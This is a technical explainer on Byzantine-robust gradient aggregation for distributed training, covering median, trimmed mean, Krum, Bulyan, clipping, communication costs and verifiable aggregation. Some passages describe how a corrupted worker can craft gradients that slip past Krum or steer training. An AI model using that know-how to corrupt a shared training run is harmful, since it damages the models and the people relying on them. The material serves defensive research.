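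Finally, a hook only handles gradients, so it cannot stop a corrupted process from giving every worker a bad model when PyTorch copies out the starting parameters. A median hook that handles NaN correctly could work well against a defective chip that occasionally produces a huge number, but it is much weaker protection against someone who controls one of the machines.

TensorFlow has two built-in ways to combine values across workers, a sum and a mean. A programmer who writes a custom training loop can gather the individual gradients and apply another rule. Garfield made this easier by packaging four robust rules as operations for both TensorFlow and PyTorch. The user specifies the rule, the number of inputs and f, then passes in the gradients.

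Research software of this kind needs continual maintenance, however, because a patch to TensorFlow's internal code may stop working whenever that code changes. AggregaThor, the system by Damaskinos and colleagues, used TensorFlow 1.10, and Garfield used 2.3. The Center for Digital Trust at the Swiss university EPFL lists its support for AggregaThor as inactive. Some federated-learning libraries include robust aggregation rules, but a team training in an ordinary data centre would have to switch systems to use them.

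### The developers' reasons

PyTorch's developers say they average gradients so that distributed training gives the same result as training on one machine. The developers of both frameworks say they left out authorization and encryption for speed. But neither framework's security policy, nor PyTorch's documentation of its group operations and hooks, records a decision to reject robust aggregation or gives a reason for leaving it out. By contrast, XGBoost's developers state that they decided against encryption. PyTorch's or TensorFlow's developers may have discussed robust aggregation elsewhere, for instance in an issue tracker.

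Researchers have also suggested reasons for the frameworks' design. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) points out that averaging is provably optimal if no worker misbehaves and all the workers stay synchronized. Guerraoui and colleagues attribute TensorFlow's shared design to performance, and add that the frameworks' communication tools assume machines are trustworthy and always available. These explanations come from outsiders who were proposing robust alternatives, but the two policies support the point about trust.

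The most likely explanation is that the question rarely came up. Developers who assume that every machine is trustworthy and works correctly have little reason to consider a robust rule, since under that assumption it adds overhead and brings no benefit. But the policies justify only part of the assumption. A private network can keep attackers out, but it doesn't protect against a defective chip or a software bug on a machine that belongs there.

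## How do robust aggregation rules work, and how much computation do they need?

Robust aggregation rules either discard extreme updates or limit their influence. Some work on one parameter at a time and need as much computation as averaging, up to a constant factor. Others measure the distances between whole gradients, which takes on the order of n times as much computation as averaging for n gradients.

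Suppose seven workers send these values for one parameter: 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and −50. The −50 is corrupted, and the operator has set f to 1. The six honest values average about 1.07, so a good rule should return a value close to that. The mean of all seven is about −6.23, which would move the parameter in the wrong direction by a step almost six times too long.

### Median and trimmed mean

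For each of the d parameters, the coordinate-wise median sorts the n values and returns the middle one. In the example it returns 1.0. If n is at least 2f + 1, most values come from honest workers, so the middle value lies within the range of the honest workers' values. The result may not match any single worker's gradient, because the middle value can come from a different worker for each parameter.

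A program can find the median of n numbers in time proportional to n, without fully sorting them. For d parameters, this takes on the order of nd operations. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives this figure in a list of operation counts for the main rules. These counts leave out constant factors. The median is slower than the mean because it takes several comparisons per value, while the mean takes one addition.

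The trimmed mean removes the f largest and f smallest values for each parameter and averages the remaining n − 2f. In the example it drops −50 and 1.4, and the other five average 1.0. The 1.4 is honest, but the rule always removes values from both ends, whichever side the corrupted ones are on. It needs at least 2f + 1 workers, and with exactly that many, only the median remains. Allouah and colleagues estimate that it takes on the order of nd log n operations, assuming that the program sorts the values. A program that only looked for the two cut-off points could avoid most of the sorting.

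### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum, a rule from Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole gradients by the squared Euclidean distance between them, which is the sum of the squared differences across all d parameters.

A simpler rule picks the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two Byzantine workers can defeat it together. Suppose five honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. One Byzantine worker sends −50, which pulls the mean far from the honest values, and the other sends −7.5, which is the mean of all seven values. The mean minimizes total squared distance, so the rule picks −7.5. Its total is about 2,168, compared with about 2,673 for the honest value 1.0.

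Krum avoids this by ignoring each gradient's most distant neighbours:

1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of gradients.
2. For each gradient, add up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. This sum is its score.
3. Return the gradient with the lowest score. If several tie, return the one from the worker with the lowest number.

With two attackers and seven workers, Krum scores each gradient by its distances to its three nearest neighbours. The −7.5 now scores about 212, while 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the lowest score at 0.06, so Krum returns one of them.

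The number n − f − 2 comes from the proof. An honest gradient has at least n − f − 1 other honest gradients around it, one more than the number of neighbours Krum counts, so Krum leaves out at least one of them. The one left out is at least as far away as every counted neighbour, so a corrupted gradient among those neighbours can be no farther away than that honest gradient. This argument requires n to be at least 2f + 3.

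In the original example, with f = 1, each value has four neighbours:

| Value sent | Squared distances to the four nearest | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 1.2 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.04, 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 1.4 | 0.04, 0.09, 0.16, 0.25 | 0.54 |
| −50 | 2,580.64, 2,590.81, 2,601.00, 2,611.21 | 10,383.66 |

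Krum returns 1.0. Allouah and colleagues analyse a slightly different version that ignores only the f most distant gradients and needs just 2f + 1 workers. This version scores each gradient against five neighbours, and 1.1 gets the lowest score.

Krum uses one worker's gradient and throws away the rest, so it loses the noise reduction from averaging. Multi-Krum instead averages the m gradients with the lowest scores. With m = 4, it averages 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which gives 1.05. Blanchard and colleagues suggested this variant without proving it safe. Damaskinos and colleagues later proved that it tolerates f Byzantine workers for any m up to n − f − 2, which is 4 in this example.

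### Searching for the tightest group

Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) measures the diameter of every possible group of n − f gradients, which is the largest distance between any two members, and averages the group with the smallest diameter. In the example there are seven groups of six. The group without −50 has a diameter of 0.6, while every other group has a diameter of at least 51.2. MDA therefore returns the exact mean of the honest gradients, about 1.07. If the attacker had instead sent a value such as 0.85, it could easily have ended up in the chosen group and changed the result.

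MDA needs only 2f + 1 workers, but the number of groups grows very quickly. With 19 workers, there are 19 groups if f is 1 and 3,876 if f is 4. With 40 workers and f = 10, there are about 848 million. Blanchard and colleagues considered this approach in 2017 and called the amount of computation "prohibitive". *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (2019) still used it to defend against Byzantine workers.

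Published operation counts for MDA differ. Guerraoui and colleagues add the number of groups to the n²d operations for computing distances. Allouah and colleagues multiply the number of groups by n² before adding it, presumably because finding a group's diameter requires checking up to about n²/2 distances. The higher count is more realistic for a program that checks each group separately. By either count, MDA is practical only when f or n is small.

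MDA tolerates noisier gradients than the median or Krum. The proofs for these rules require the true gradient to be longer than some multiple of the noise in one worker's gradient. With 19 workers and f = 4, the multiples that Guerraoui and colleagues list come to about 0.75 for MDA, 3.9 for the median and 9.6 for Krum. Larger mini-batches make the condition easier to meet by reducing the noise, but it becomes harder to meet late in training, when the true gradient shrinks. Their Garfield library includes a tool that runs a few training steps and reports how often the condition holds.

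These conditions are sufficient for the proofs to work, so a rule may still do well when its condition fails.

### Geometric median and centered clipping

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all n gradients. The mean instead minimises the sum of squared distances, which gives outliers much more influence. With a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, which is 1.0 in the example.

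The geometric median is robust because moving far from the honest gradients increases the total distance it minimizes. If a point moves a distance s away from the honest gradients and towards corrupted ones, its distance to each of the f corrupted gradients falls by at most s. Once the point is well outside the honest cluster, its distance to each of the n − f honest gradients grows by nearly s. The total distance therefore rises by at least about (n − 2f) · s, so the point that minimizes it cannot be far from the honest cluster. This argument requires a majority of honest workers, which again means at least 2f + 1 workers in total.

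The geometric median of vectors has no general formula, so programs approximate it. A common method starts with a guess, takes a weighted average in which gradients farther from the guess count for less, and repeats from the new point. With n gradients of d entries each, every pass takes on the order of nd operations. Allouah and colleagues give a figure on the order of nd + d/ε² operations for a faster class of algorithms, where ε is the permitted error.

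Centered clipping also starts with a guess v, usually the combined update from the previous step. Ruan and colleagues list it among the standard robust rules and credit it to a 2021 paper by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi. It shortens any worker's difference from v that exceeds a chosen radius τ, and then averages the differences:

new v = v + (1/n) · Σᵢ (vᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖vᵢ − v‖)

If v is 1.0 and τ is 0.5 in the example, the honest differences stay the same and sum to 0.4, and the corrupted difference of −51 becomes −0.5. The total is −0.1, so the new v is 1.0 − 0.1/7, or about 0.99. In one pass, f corrupted updates can shift the result by at most fτ/n, however large they are.

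Centered clipping takes only on the order of nd operations per pass, but it needs a good starting guess and a suitable clipping radius τ. If it started from 0, it would clip every difference, including the honest ones, and one pass would reach only 0.36. The formula doesn't use f, but the operator has to choose τ, and a value that suits the start of training may be too large later, when honest gradients are smaller.

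### Why comparing gradients costs more than averaging them

Averaging n gradients of d values each takes about nd additions. Krum, Multi-Krum and MDA need the distances between all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of gradients. For each pair and each parameter, the server does three operations, since it subtracts one value from the other, squares the difference and adds it to a running total. That comes to about 1.5 · n(n − 1) · d operations, or on the order of n²d.

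With 10 workers, computing the distances takes 135 operations per parameter, compared with 10 for averaging. With 100 workers, it takes 14,850, compared with 100. Ten times as many workers therefore require ten times as much computation for averaging and 110 times as much for the distances.

Both counts are proportional to d, so their ratio stays the same as the model grows. With 19 workers, computing the distances takes 27 times as many operations as averaging. For the 1.75-million-parameter model from the AggregaThor tests, averaging takes about 33 million operations and the distances about 900 million. For a model with a billion parameters, averaging takes 19 billion and the distances 513 billion.

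The AggregaThor paper (Damaskinos et al.) gives n²d as the computation needed for both Multi-Krum and Bulyan, then wrongly calls this "essentially the same" as averaging when d is much larger than n. The paper correctly gives nd for the server's averaging elsewhere, and n²d is n times larger than that, whatever the value of d.

Blanchard and colleagues give Krum's total computation as n² · (d + log n) for n workers and d parameters. The log n term comes from sorting the distances, and it is negligible when d is in the millions.

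Damaskinos and colleagues may have meant that both amounts of computation grow in proportion to the size of the model. Three of them make that narrower point in a later paper, *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019). They say their combination of Multi-Krum and Bulyan needs computation on the order of d, the number of parameters, "like averaging", which is true if the number of workers, n, stays fixed. They contrast it with methods from fraud detection whose computation grows with d² or faster. For a model with a billion parameters, d² is 10¹⁸, which makes those methods infeasible, while n²d operations are still practical, though demanding.

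Running time is also hard to predict from operation counts alone, because a GPU can compute many distances at once and the server may spend much longer waiting for gradients to arrive.

### Weak resilience, strong resilience and Bulyan

A rule has weak Byzantine resilience if training still converges to a point where the gradient of the loss is zero, even with f Byzantine workers. To prove this for Krum, Blanchard and colleagues showed that its average output is within a fixed angle of less than 90 degrees from the true gradient, and they limited how widely the output can vary.

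Weak resilience does not guarantee an accurate model, because the loss function of a neural network has many points where the gradient is zero, and the model may be inaccurate at some of them. An attacker could let training converge but steer it towards one of these inaccurate points.

Distance-based rules leave the attacker room to do this, and that room grows with the square root of d. Suppose a model has a million parameters and each honest gradient has random noise of about 0.001 in every parameter. An honest gradient then lies about 0.001 · √1,000,000 = 1 from the true gradient, and two honest gradients lie about √2, or 1.41, apart.

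Suppose a Byzantine worker averages many honest gradients to get a close estimate of the true one, then adds 0.9 to the entry for one parameter. The result is about √(1 + 0.81), or 1.35, away from each honest gradient, which is closer than the honest gradients are to one another. Krum will therefore choose it, although that entry is wrong by 900 times the usual noise. With 100 times as many parameters, the attacker could make this error ten times larger.

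*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) presents a simple attack on this weakness and reports that it was highly effective on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The paper proposes Bulyan as the remedy.

A rule is strongly Byzantine resilient if it is weakly resilient and its output in each parameter is also close to the value from some honest worker, with an expected difference on the order of 1/√d. In 2019, Damaskinos and colleagues knew of only two methods that provided strong resilience, Bulyan and Draco. Draco has several workers compute the same gradients.

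Bulyan combines a distance-based rule with a median:

1. Run Krum on all n gradients, set the winner aside, and run Krum again on the rest. Repeat until n − 2f − 2 gradients have been selected.
2. For each parameter, find the median of the selected values.
3. Average the n − 4f − 2 selected values closest to that median.

The first step removes gradients that are far from the others, and the remaining steps catch a gradient that is normal overall but wrong in a few parameters. In the example, Bulyan selects three gradients and keeps only the value closest to their median, which gives 1.0.

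Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 workers to tolerate f corrupted updates, since otherwise no values would remain for the last step. With 19 workers, it tolerates only four, while Krum tolerates eight and the median nine.

Descriptions of Bulyan differ slightly. The numbers above match *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), but *FedGraM* (2025) describes Bulyan as selecting n − 2f gradients and averaging n − 4f values. The 2021 paper's smaller selection makes more sense when Krum is the underlying rule. If Bulyan selected n − 2f gradients with seven workers and f = 1, Krum would have to choose the fifth gradient from the three remaining, and its formula would give each of them zero neighbours.

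Bulyan runs Krum up to n times, so running it from scratch each time would take far more than n²d operations. Damaskinos and colleagues avoid this by computing the distances once and only updating the scores after each selection. The medians and averages add roughly nd operations, so the total stays on the order of n²d.

Damaskinos and colleagues suggest that weak resilience may be enough against attackers with no more computing power than the server. They estimate that finding the most harmful gradient Multi-Krum would still accept takes about 10²⁰ operations per step, for 100 workers and a billion parameters. But they assume a precision of one part in a billion, which an attacker hardly needs. The attack in the example above, which averages the honest gradients and changes one parameter, takes only about nd operations, so their estimate is a weak reason to leave Bulyan out.

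### Measuring how far a rule can be wrong

Weak and strong resilience do not show how much better one rule is than another. Recent papers mostly compare rules by κ, a factor in the definition of robustness that Ruan and colleagues take from Allouah and colleagues, who call it (f, κ)-robustness. The definition requires that, whichever n − f workers are honest, the squared distance between the rule's output and the average of their updates is at most κ times the spread of those updates, so a smaller κ is better.

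This has to hold for every possible choice of honest workers because the values alone can't be used to identify them. In the example, the median is 1.0. If −50 is the corrupted value, the squared error is about 0.11 times the honest spread. But if −50 is an honest outlier and 1.4 is the corrupted value, the honest average is −7.5 and the squared error is 0.2 times the honest spread.

No rule can guarantee a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 1/5 for seven workers and f = 1. Allouah and colleagues prove this bound using a case in which n − f workers send 0 and f workers send 1.

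Suppose f of the n workers send 1 and the rest send 0. If the workers that sent 1 are the corrupted ones, the honest updates are all 0 and their spread is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0. If f of the workers that sent 0 are corrupted instead, the rule receives the same numbers and still returns 0, but the honest average is f/(n − f). The squared error is then f²/(n − f)² and the honest spread is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)², so the squared error is f/(n − 2f) times the spread.

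Allouah and colleagues also proved a value of κ for several rules. For 100 workers, their formulas give:

| Rule | f = 1 | f = 10 | f = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible κ | 0.01 | 0.13 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.84 | 36 |
| Median or geometric median | 4.1 | 5.1 | 36 |
| Krum (the version for 2f + 1 workers) | 6.1 | 6.8 | 18 |

The trimmed mean has by far the best guarantee when the number of corrupted updates, f, is small. The guarantees for the median and Krum hardly improve as f falls, because of a weakness in the rules themselves rather than a gap in the proofs. Suppose three honest workers send −1, three send 1, and one corrupted worker also sends 1. The honest average is 0, but the median and Krum both return 1, while the trimmed mean returns 0.2.

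Centered clipping with a fixed radius τ does not meet the definition. If all the honest workers send 1.0, their spread is zero, so the definition requires the rule to return exactly 1.0. But one corrupted update among n could shift the result by up to τ/n. To meet the definition, the radius would have to shrink along with the spread of the honest updates.

The attack that exploits large models can still succeed when κ is bounded, because the bound limits the total error across all parameters and the attacker can put all of that error into one of them. The trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median are safer against this attack because their bounds hold for each parameter separately.

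Extra computation can improve a weak κ. Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues introduced, replaces each gradient with the average of its n − f nearest gradients, including itself, before the server applies another rule. In the seven-worker example, each of the six honest values becomes 1.07 and −50 becomes −7.5. The median then returns 1.07, the exact honest mean. Gupta, Honsell and colleagues note in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2026) that with this step the trimmed mean and the geometric median both come within a constant factor of the lowest possible κ, provided that f stays clearly below half of n. But mixing requires all the pairwise distances, which raises the median's computation from nd operations to n²d.

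The table below gives the requirements of each rule without mixing. The operation counts leave out constant factors, and C(n, f) is the number of ways to choose f of the n workers.

| Rule | Workers needed | Operation count | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Tolerates no corrupted updates | nd | −6.23 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2f + 1 | nd | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 2f + 1 | nd log n | 1.0 |
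| Geometric median | 2f + 1 | nd + d/ε² | 1.0 |
| Centered clipping | At least 2f + 1, with a suitable start and radius | nd per pass | 0.99 |
| Krum | 2f + 3 | n²d | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 2f + 3 | n²d | 1.05 |
| Bulyan | 4f + 3 | n²d | 1.0 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 2f + 1 | n²d + n² · C(n, f) | 1.07 |

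## Why is a sum cheaper to combine across machines than a median?

A machine that receives another worker's gradient can add its own and pass on only the sum, which is no larger than either gradient. Any number of machines can therefore average their gradients while each sends less than two gradients' worth of data. A median doesn't allow this, because the median of some of the values is not enough to work out the median of all. The simplest way to compute a median without a server is to send every gradient to every machine, which with 64 workers takes 32 times as much traffic as averaging. Traffic is the same as for averaging if each machine instead aggregates one slice of the parameters for all the others, but then each machine depends on the others to aggregate their slices correctly.

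### Ring all-reduce

In a ring all-reduce, each worker sends data only to the next worker in a ring. *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (2024) describes the procedure for four workers, each of which divides its gradient into four equal slices:

1. Each worker sends one slice to its neighbour. All four send different slices.
2. The neighbour adds its own version of that slice and sends the sum onward.
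3. After three steps, each worker holds the complete sum for one slice. This first half is called reduce-scatter.
4. The workers pass the completed sums around the ring. After three more steps, every worker has all four. This second half is called all-gather.

Suppose the workers' values in the first slice are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Worker 1 sends 1 to worker 2, which adds its own 2 and sends 3 to worker 3. Worker 3 adds its own 3 and sends 6 to worker 4, which adds its own 4 and gets 10. Worker 4 then sends the 10 around the ring. The other three slices start from other workers and travel at the same time, so every connection stays in use.

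If a gradient has size M, each slice has size M/n. Each half takes n − 1 steps, and in every step a worker sends one slice and receives one. The traffic per machine in each direction is therefore

2 · (n − 1) · M/n = 2(n − 1)/n · M.

This is 1.5M for four workers and about 1.97M for 64, and it never reaches 2M. But a central server has to receive n gradients, so its traffic doubles when the number of workers doubles.

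No other method can do better. According to *Efficient Direct-Connect Topologies for Collective Communications* (2022), each machine must send and receive at least (n − 1)/n · M in each half. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) credits Patarasuk and Yuan with a matching result for the whole operation, that at least one machine must send 2(n − 1)/n · M and at least one must receive that much.

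The ring takes 126 steps for 64 workers, and each step adds a delay. *Optimal, Non-pipelined Reduce-scatter and Allreduce Algorithms* (Träff, 2024) describes a reduce-scatter that moves the same amount of data in 6 steps instead of 63 for 64 workers.

### Why a median can't be built up in stages

The ring relies on addition being associative, meaning that grouping does not affect the total: (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). On a computer this is only approximately true, because rounding can change the last digits. The workers' models still stay identical, because PyTorch's all-reduce gives every machine exactly the same bits.

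Reordering values doesn't change their median, but splitting them into groups and taking the median of the group medians can give a different result. Suppose nine workers send 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10, which have a median of 5. If three machines take the medians of (1, 2, 9), (3, 4, 10) and (5, 6, 7), they get 2, 4 and 6, whose median is 4.

No later step can correct this, because the group medians leave out information. The groups (1, 2, 3) and (2, 2, 2) both have a median of 2. If two more workers each send 0, the overall median is 1 with the first group and 2 with the second. A machine that received only the group's median could not determine the overall median.

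A median of medians still resists some corrupted updates, but fewer than an ordinary median. With 81 workers, the ordinary median tolerates 40 corrupted ones. If machines instead take medians of three values at a time over four rounds, an attacker can control a group by controlling two of its three members. Controlling 16 workers in the right places (2 × 2 × 2 × 2) is therefore enough to dictate the result.

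Some robust rules can also be computed with all-reduces. For f = 1, the trimmed mean of each parameter is (sum − minimum − maximum)/(n − 2), and an all-reduce can find each of these three quantities. In the earlier example of seven workers, one of which sends −50, this gives (−43.6 + 50 − 1.4)/5 = 1.0. Using three all-reduces instead of one triples the traffic. The method also fails when a corrupted value is extreme enough. Subtracting an infinite value from the sum produces NaN, and with a value such as 10¹⁹, rounding erases the honest values.

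One pass of centered clipping is also a sum, since it adds up the workers' clipped differences from a shared starting point. Each worker could clip its own difference before an ordinary all-reduce. That would limit the damage from a chip that miscalculates a gradient but clips it correctly. A Byzantine worker, however, could skip the clipping.

Krum can't work in stages because each gradient's score depends on its distances to the others. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (Gillespie, 2026) proved this for Multi-Krum with a counterexample of six gradients, each with 200 parameters, and f = 1. Selecting from the first five, then adding the sixth to the survivors and selecting again, gave a different set of gradients than selecting from all six at once, though both sets were the same size.

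Machines can find a median using only sums, but it takes many rounds. In each round, *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) has every participant report whether its value is at or below a trial number. The count of yes answers is a sum, and it shows whether the median lies above or below the trial number. Each round halves the range that could contain the median, so 16 rounds narrow it to 1/65,536 of its original width. *GISKARD* is designed for private training among very large numbers of participants, where adding up yes-or-no answers in secret is much easier than sorting in secret.

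### What frameworks build on addition

PyTorch groups gradients into buckets, which hold 25 MiB by default, so that it can combine some gradients while it computes others. The backward pass begins with the model's last layers, so PyTorch fills the buckets in reverse order of the parameters. An 8-billion-parameter gradient at 2 bytes per value fills about 610 buckets. A coordinate-wise median could also be combined during the backward pass, but Krum could not, because it needs the whole gradient.

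Large clusters often add gradients within each server first, because the connections between GPUs in a server are much faster than the network between servers. In their ResNet-50 runs, Goyal and colleagues summed the gradients of the eight GPUs in each server, combined those sums across servers, and copied the result back to every GPU. Each server therefore contributed one gradient to the network exchange instead of eight.

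Some networks do the addition inside their switches, the devices that forward data between machines. Each machine then sends its gradient once and receives the total once, which cuts its traffic in each direction from nearly 2M to M. This is below the all-reduce minimum, which applies only when the machines do all the adding themselves. A switch has little memory, but a running total needs space for only one value per parameter, however many workers there are. An exact median would generally need space for many of the workers' values at once.

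Sharded training saves memory by making each machine responsible for part of the model. AdamW keeps two running records for every parameter. At 4 bytes each, these take up 64 GB for 8 billion parameters, or 1 GB per machine when split across 64 machines. PyTorch's *ZeroRedundancyOptimizer* divides an optimiser's records this way. A machine that updates one slice of the parameters needs the combined gradient for only that slice. Fully sharded systems therefore stop after the reduce-scatter, update each slice on the machine that holds it, and gather the new parameters when they need them.

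NVIDIA's NCCL library, like PyTorch's all-reduce, offers only operations that work in stages. It computes even an average as a sum, dividing each worker's values by the number of workers before adding them. Programmers can define their own operations, but NVIDIA's *User Defined Reduction Operators* describes only one kind, which multiplies each worker's values by a chosen number and then adds them. NVIDIA's guide still listed no other kind in June 2026.

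### The traffic for 8 billion parameters and 64 workers

In this example, 64 workers train a model with 8 billion parameters and 2 bytes per gradient value. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size of a gradient as the number of parameters times the bytes per value, which gives 16 GB here. One sixty-fourth of that is 0.25 GB. The figures below are calculated from the formulas, not measured.

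| Method | Data each machine receives per step | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ring all-reduce | 31.5 GB | 2 × 63 × 0.25 GB |
| Every gradient to every machine | 1,008 GB | 63 × 16 GB |
| Median by 16 rounds of counting, with one byte per count | 252 GB | 16 × 2 × 63/64 × 8 GB |
| Coordinate-wise rule, one slice per machine | 31.5 GB | 63 × 0.25 GB + 63 × 0.25 GB |

With a connection of 50 GB per second, an all-reduce would take at least 0.63 seconds, while sending every gradient to every machine would take about 20 seconds. With n workers, the second method always needs n/2 times as much traffic as the first, so 1,024 workers would need 512 times as much. A single central server would receive 1,024 GB from the 64 workers, so its connection would be a similar bottleneck, even though each worker would send and receive only 16 GB.

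How much this slows training depends on how long the rest of the step takes and how much of the communication overlaps with it.

### One slice per machine

A coordinate-wise rule treats each parameter separately, so different machines can handle different parameters. For a median with 64 workers, the procedure is:

1. Each worker divides its gradient into 64 slices and sends the first to worker 1, the second to worker 2, and so on.
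2. Each worker now has all 64 versions of one slice, and it takes the median for every parameter in it.
3. Each worker sends its finished slice to all the others.

The result is exactly the median that a central server would compute. Each worker sends 63 slices in the first step and 63 copies of its finished slice in the last, a total of 31.5 GB, the same as for a ring all-reduce. The workers also split the computation, so each handles 125 million parameters instead of 8 billion. PyTorch has operations for both exchanges, but its documentation describes *all_to_all*, the one for the first step, as experimental.

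Krum can also use slices, because a squared distance is a sum over parameters. The squared distance between the gradients (1, 2) and (4, 6) is 9 + 16 = 25. If one machine has the first parameter and another has the second, they can calculate 9 and 16 separately and add them. With 64 workers there are 2,016 pairs of gradients, so each machine calculates 2,016 partial distances from its slice. An all-reduce of these numbers, about 8 kilobytes at 4 bytes each, gives every machine the full distances, so they all select the same gradient. Each machine then sends out its slice of that gradient. The total traffic is still about 31.5 GB per machine.

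The machines must all use exactly the same distances. Gillespie showed that when two gradients have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one Multi-Krum selects. If the machines selected different gradients, they would assemble the update from slices from different sets of gradients. PyTorch's all-reduce avoids this by giving every machine identical totals.

Slicing keeps the traffic per machine low, but it loses the benefit of adding gradients within each server. Suppose the 64 workers are GPUs in eight servers of eight. With ordinary averaging, each server sums its own gradients first, then sends and receives 2 × 7/8 × 16 = 28 GB. For a median, each GPU must send slices of its own gradient to the 56 GPUs in other servers, which is 14 GB per GPU and 112 GB per server. Returning the finished slices takes another 14 GB if each server receives one copy and shares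 it internally. The total is 126 GB, 4.5 times as much as for averaging. Switches that add gradients can't reduce the median's traffic either.

Slicing also requires trusting every machine that aggregates a slice, because it can ignore the rule and send back any values. A single Byzantine worker could therefore set the updates for 125 million of the 8 billion parameters. With Krum it could do more damage, because false partial distances might change which gradient all 64 machines select. A robust rule doesn't protect against this, since its guarantee holds only if the aggregating machines apply it correctly.

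### Checking the machines that aggregate

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed a sliced all-reduce for groups that train a model together without a trusted server. Each machine applies centered clipping to its slice. The design assumes that fewer than half of the machines are Byzantine and that every machine has access to all the training data. Any machine can then recompute another's gradient. Each step works as follows:

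1. Every machine publishes a hash of each slice of its gradient. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change, so the machine can't alter its gradient later without being caught. It then sends out the slices, and the recipients check them against the hashes.
2. Every machine combines its slice, publishes a hash of the result, and sends the result to the others.
3. The machines jointly generate a random number that no one can predict or control, and they use it to test each combined slice.
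4. The same number selects a few machines as validators. Instead of computing a gradient for the next step, each validator recomputes another machine's gradient from the last one.

The test in step 3 works because, once the repeated passes of centered clipping settle on a result, the clipped differences from that result add up to zero. In the seven-worker example with a radius of 0.5, centered clipping settles at about 0.983, where the honest differences add up to 0.5 and the corrupted one is clipped to −0.5. If the aggregating machine falsely returned 1.2, the clipped differences would add up to −1.3.

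In a large model, each difference is a list of millions of numbers, and publishing them all would cancel the savings in traffic. Each machine therefore publishes only one number per slice, the component of its difference along a randomly chosen direction. These numbers must also add up to zero. An aggregator that knew the direction in advance could hide an error by making it perpendicular to that direction, so it must publish the hash of its result before the direction is chosen.

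Byzantine workers could still publish false numbers to cover for a dishonest aggregator, but a validator that recomputes one of their gradients will detect them. With seven Byzantine machines out of 16 and one validator, the validator is honest and checks a Byzantine machine in about 26% of steps (9/16 × 7/15). If the validator reports a problem, all the machines repeat the disputed calculation, and they ban the validator if its accusation is false.

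Some violations are visible to only one machine, such as a message that never arrives. That machine can have the offending machine removed, but only by leaving the training too. Byzantine machines gain nothing by abusing this rule, because each use removes at least one of them and at most one honest machine. For example, if seven of 16 machines were Byzantine, removing one Byzantine and one honest machine would leave six of 14, a slightly smaller share.

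These checks add little traffic. Each machine transfers on the order of d + n² numbers per step, and for 64 workers n² is only 4,096. The validators add more overhead, since using two of 16 machines as validators takes up an eighth of the computing power.

Gorbunov and colleagues tested the design on CIFAR-10 with 16 machines, seven of them Byzantine. With the stricter of two clipping settings, one validator was enough against every attack they tried except one, which required two. In that attack, the attackers kept their values within the normal spread of honest gradients. The machines usually banned all the attackers within 150 steps, and the model recovered its accuracy. In a larger test, 64 machines trained the language model ALBERT-large and banned all 31 attackers in 100 to 150 steps. That test covered only two attacks, with one run of each.

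The paper is less clear about how long clipping takes. Timed separately, clipping added less than 4% to a 28.56-second training step, even during an attack. But the paper also attributes 4.60 seconds of that step, or 16%, to aggregation, without explaining the difference.

The design can't protect training on private data, such as hospital records, because validators need the data to recompute a gradient. It also compares gradients by their hashes, so an honest worker's gradient has to match the validator's bit for bit. Machines with different chips may round differently, so an honest worker could fail the check.

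## How much slower is training with a robust rule?

In published tests with one trusted server, a robust rule lengthened each training step by 5% to 492%. Slow communication software explains most of the largest figures. In the test that best isolates the rules, training took 19% longer with Multi-Krum and 43% longer with Bulyan, and about 7 percentage points of each increase came from the surrounding software. Researchers made most of these measurements between 2019 and 2021, on image models with at most 129 million parameters. Later timing studies also used small models.

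### AggregaThor on 19 workers

In 2019, Damaskinos and colleagues timed AggregaThor against ordinary TensorFlow. All the workers were honest, so the extra time was spent on protection the run didn't need. Each of the 20 machines had two eight-core processors and a 10-gigabit Ethernet connection, and none used a GPU. One machine was the server, and the other 19 trained the 1.75-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10. The researchers set f to 4, the most that Bulyan allows with 19 workers.

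They recorded how long each system took to reach half of TensorFlow's final accuracy. The last three times below follow from the percentages they give.

| System | Time to half of final accuracy | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TensorFlow | 189 seconds | – |
| AggregaThor with averaging | about 202 seconds | 7% |
| AggregaThor with Multi-Krum | about 225 seconds | 19% |
| AggregaThor with Bulyan | about 270 seconds | 43% |

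The run with averaging is a control because it includes AggregaThor's other changes to TensorFlow but no robust rule. Multi-Krum took about 11% longer than that run, and Bulyan took about 34% longer.

Damaskinos and colleagues attribute the whole slowdown to each step taking longer, not to training needing more steps. Each worker used a large mini-batch of 250 images, and at that size even the median needed no more steps than averaging. But the test measured progress only to half of the model's final accuracy, which a model reaches early in training, when the true gradient is still large compared with the noise. The test would therefore have missed a slowdown that occurred only in the later stages.

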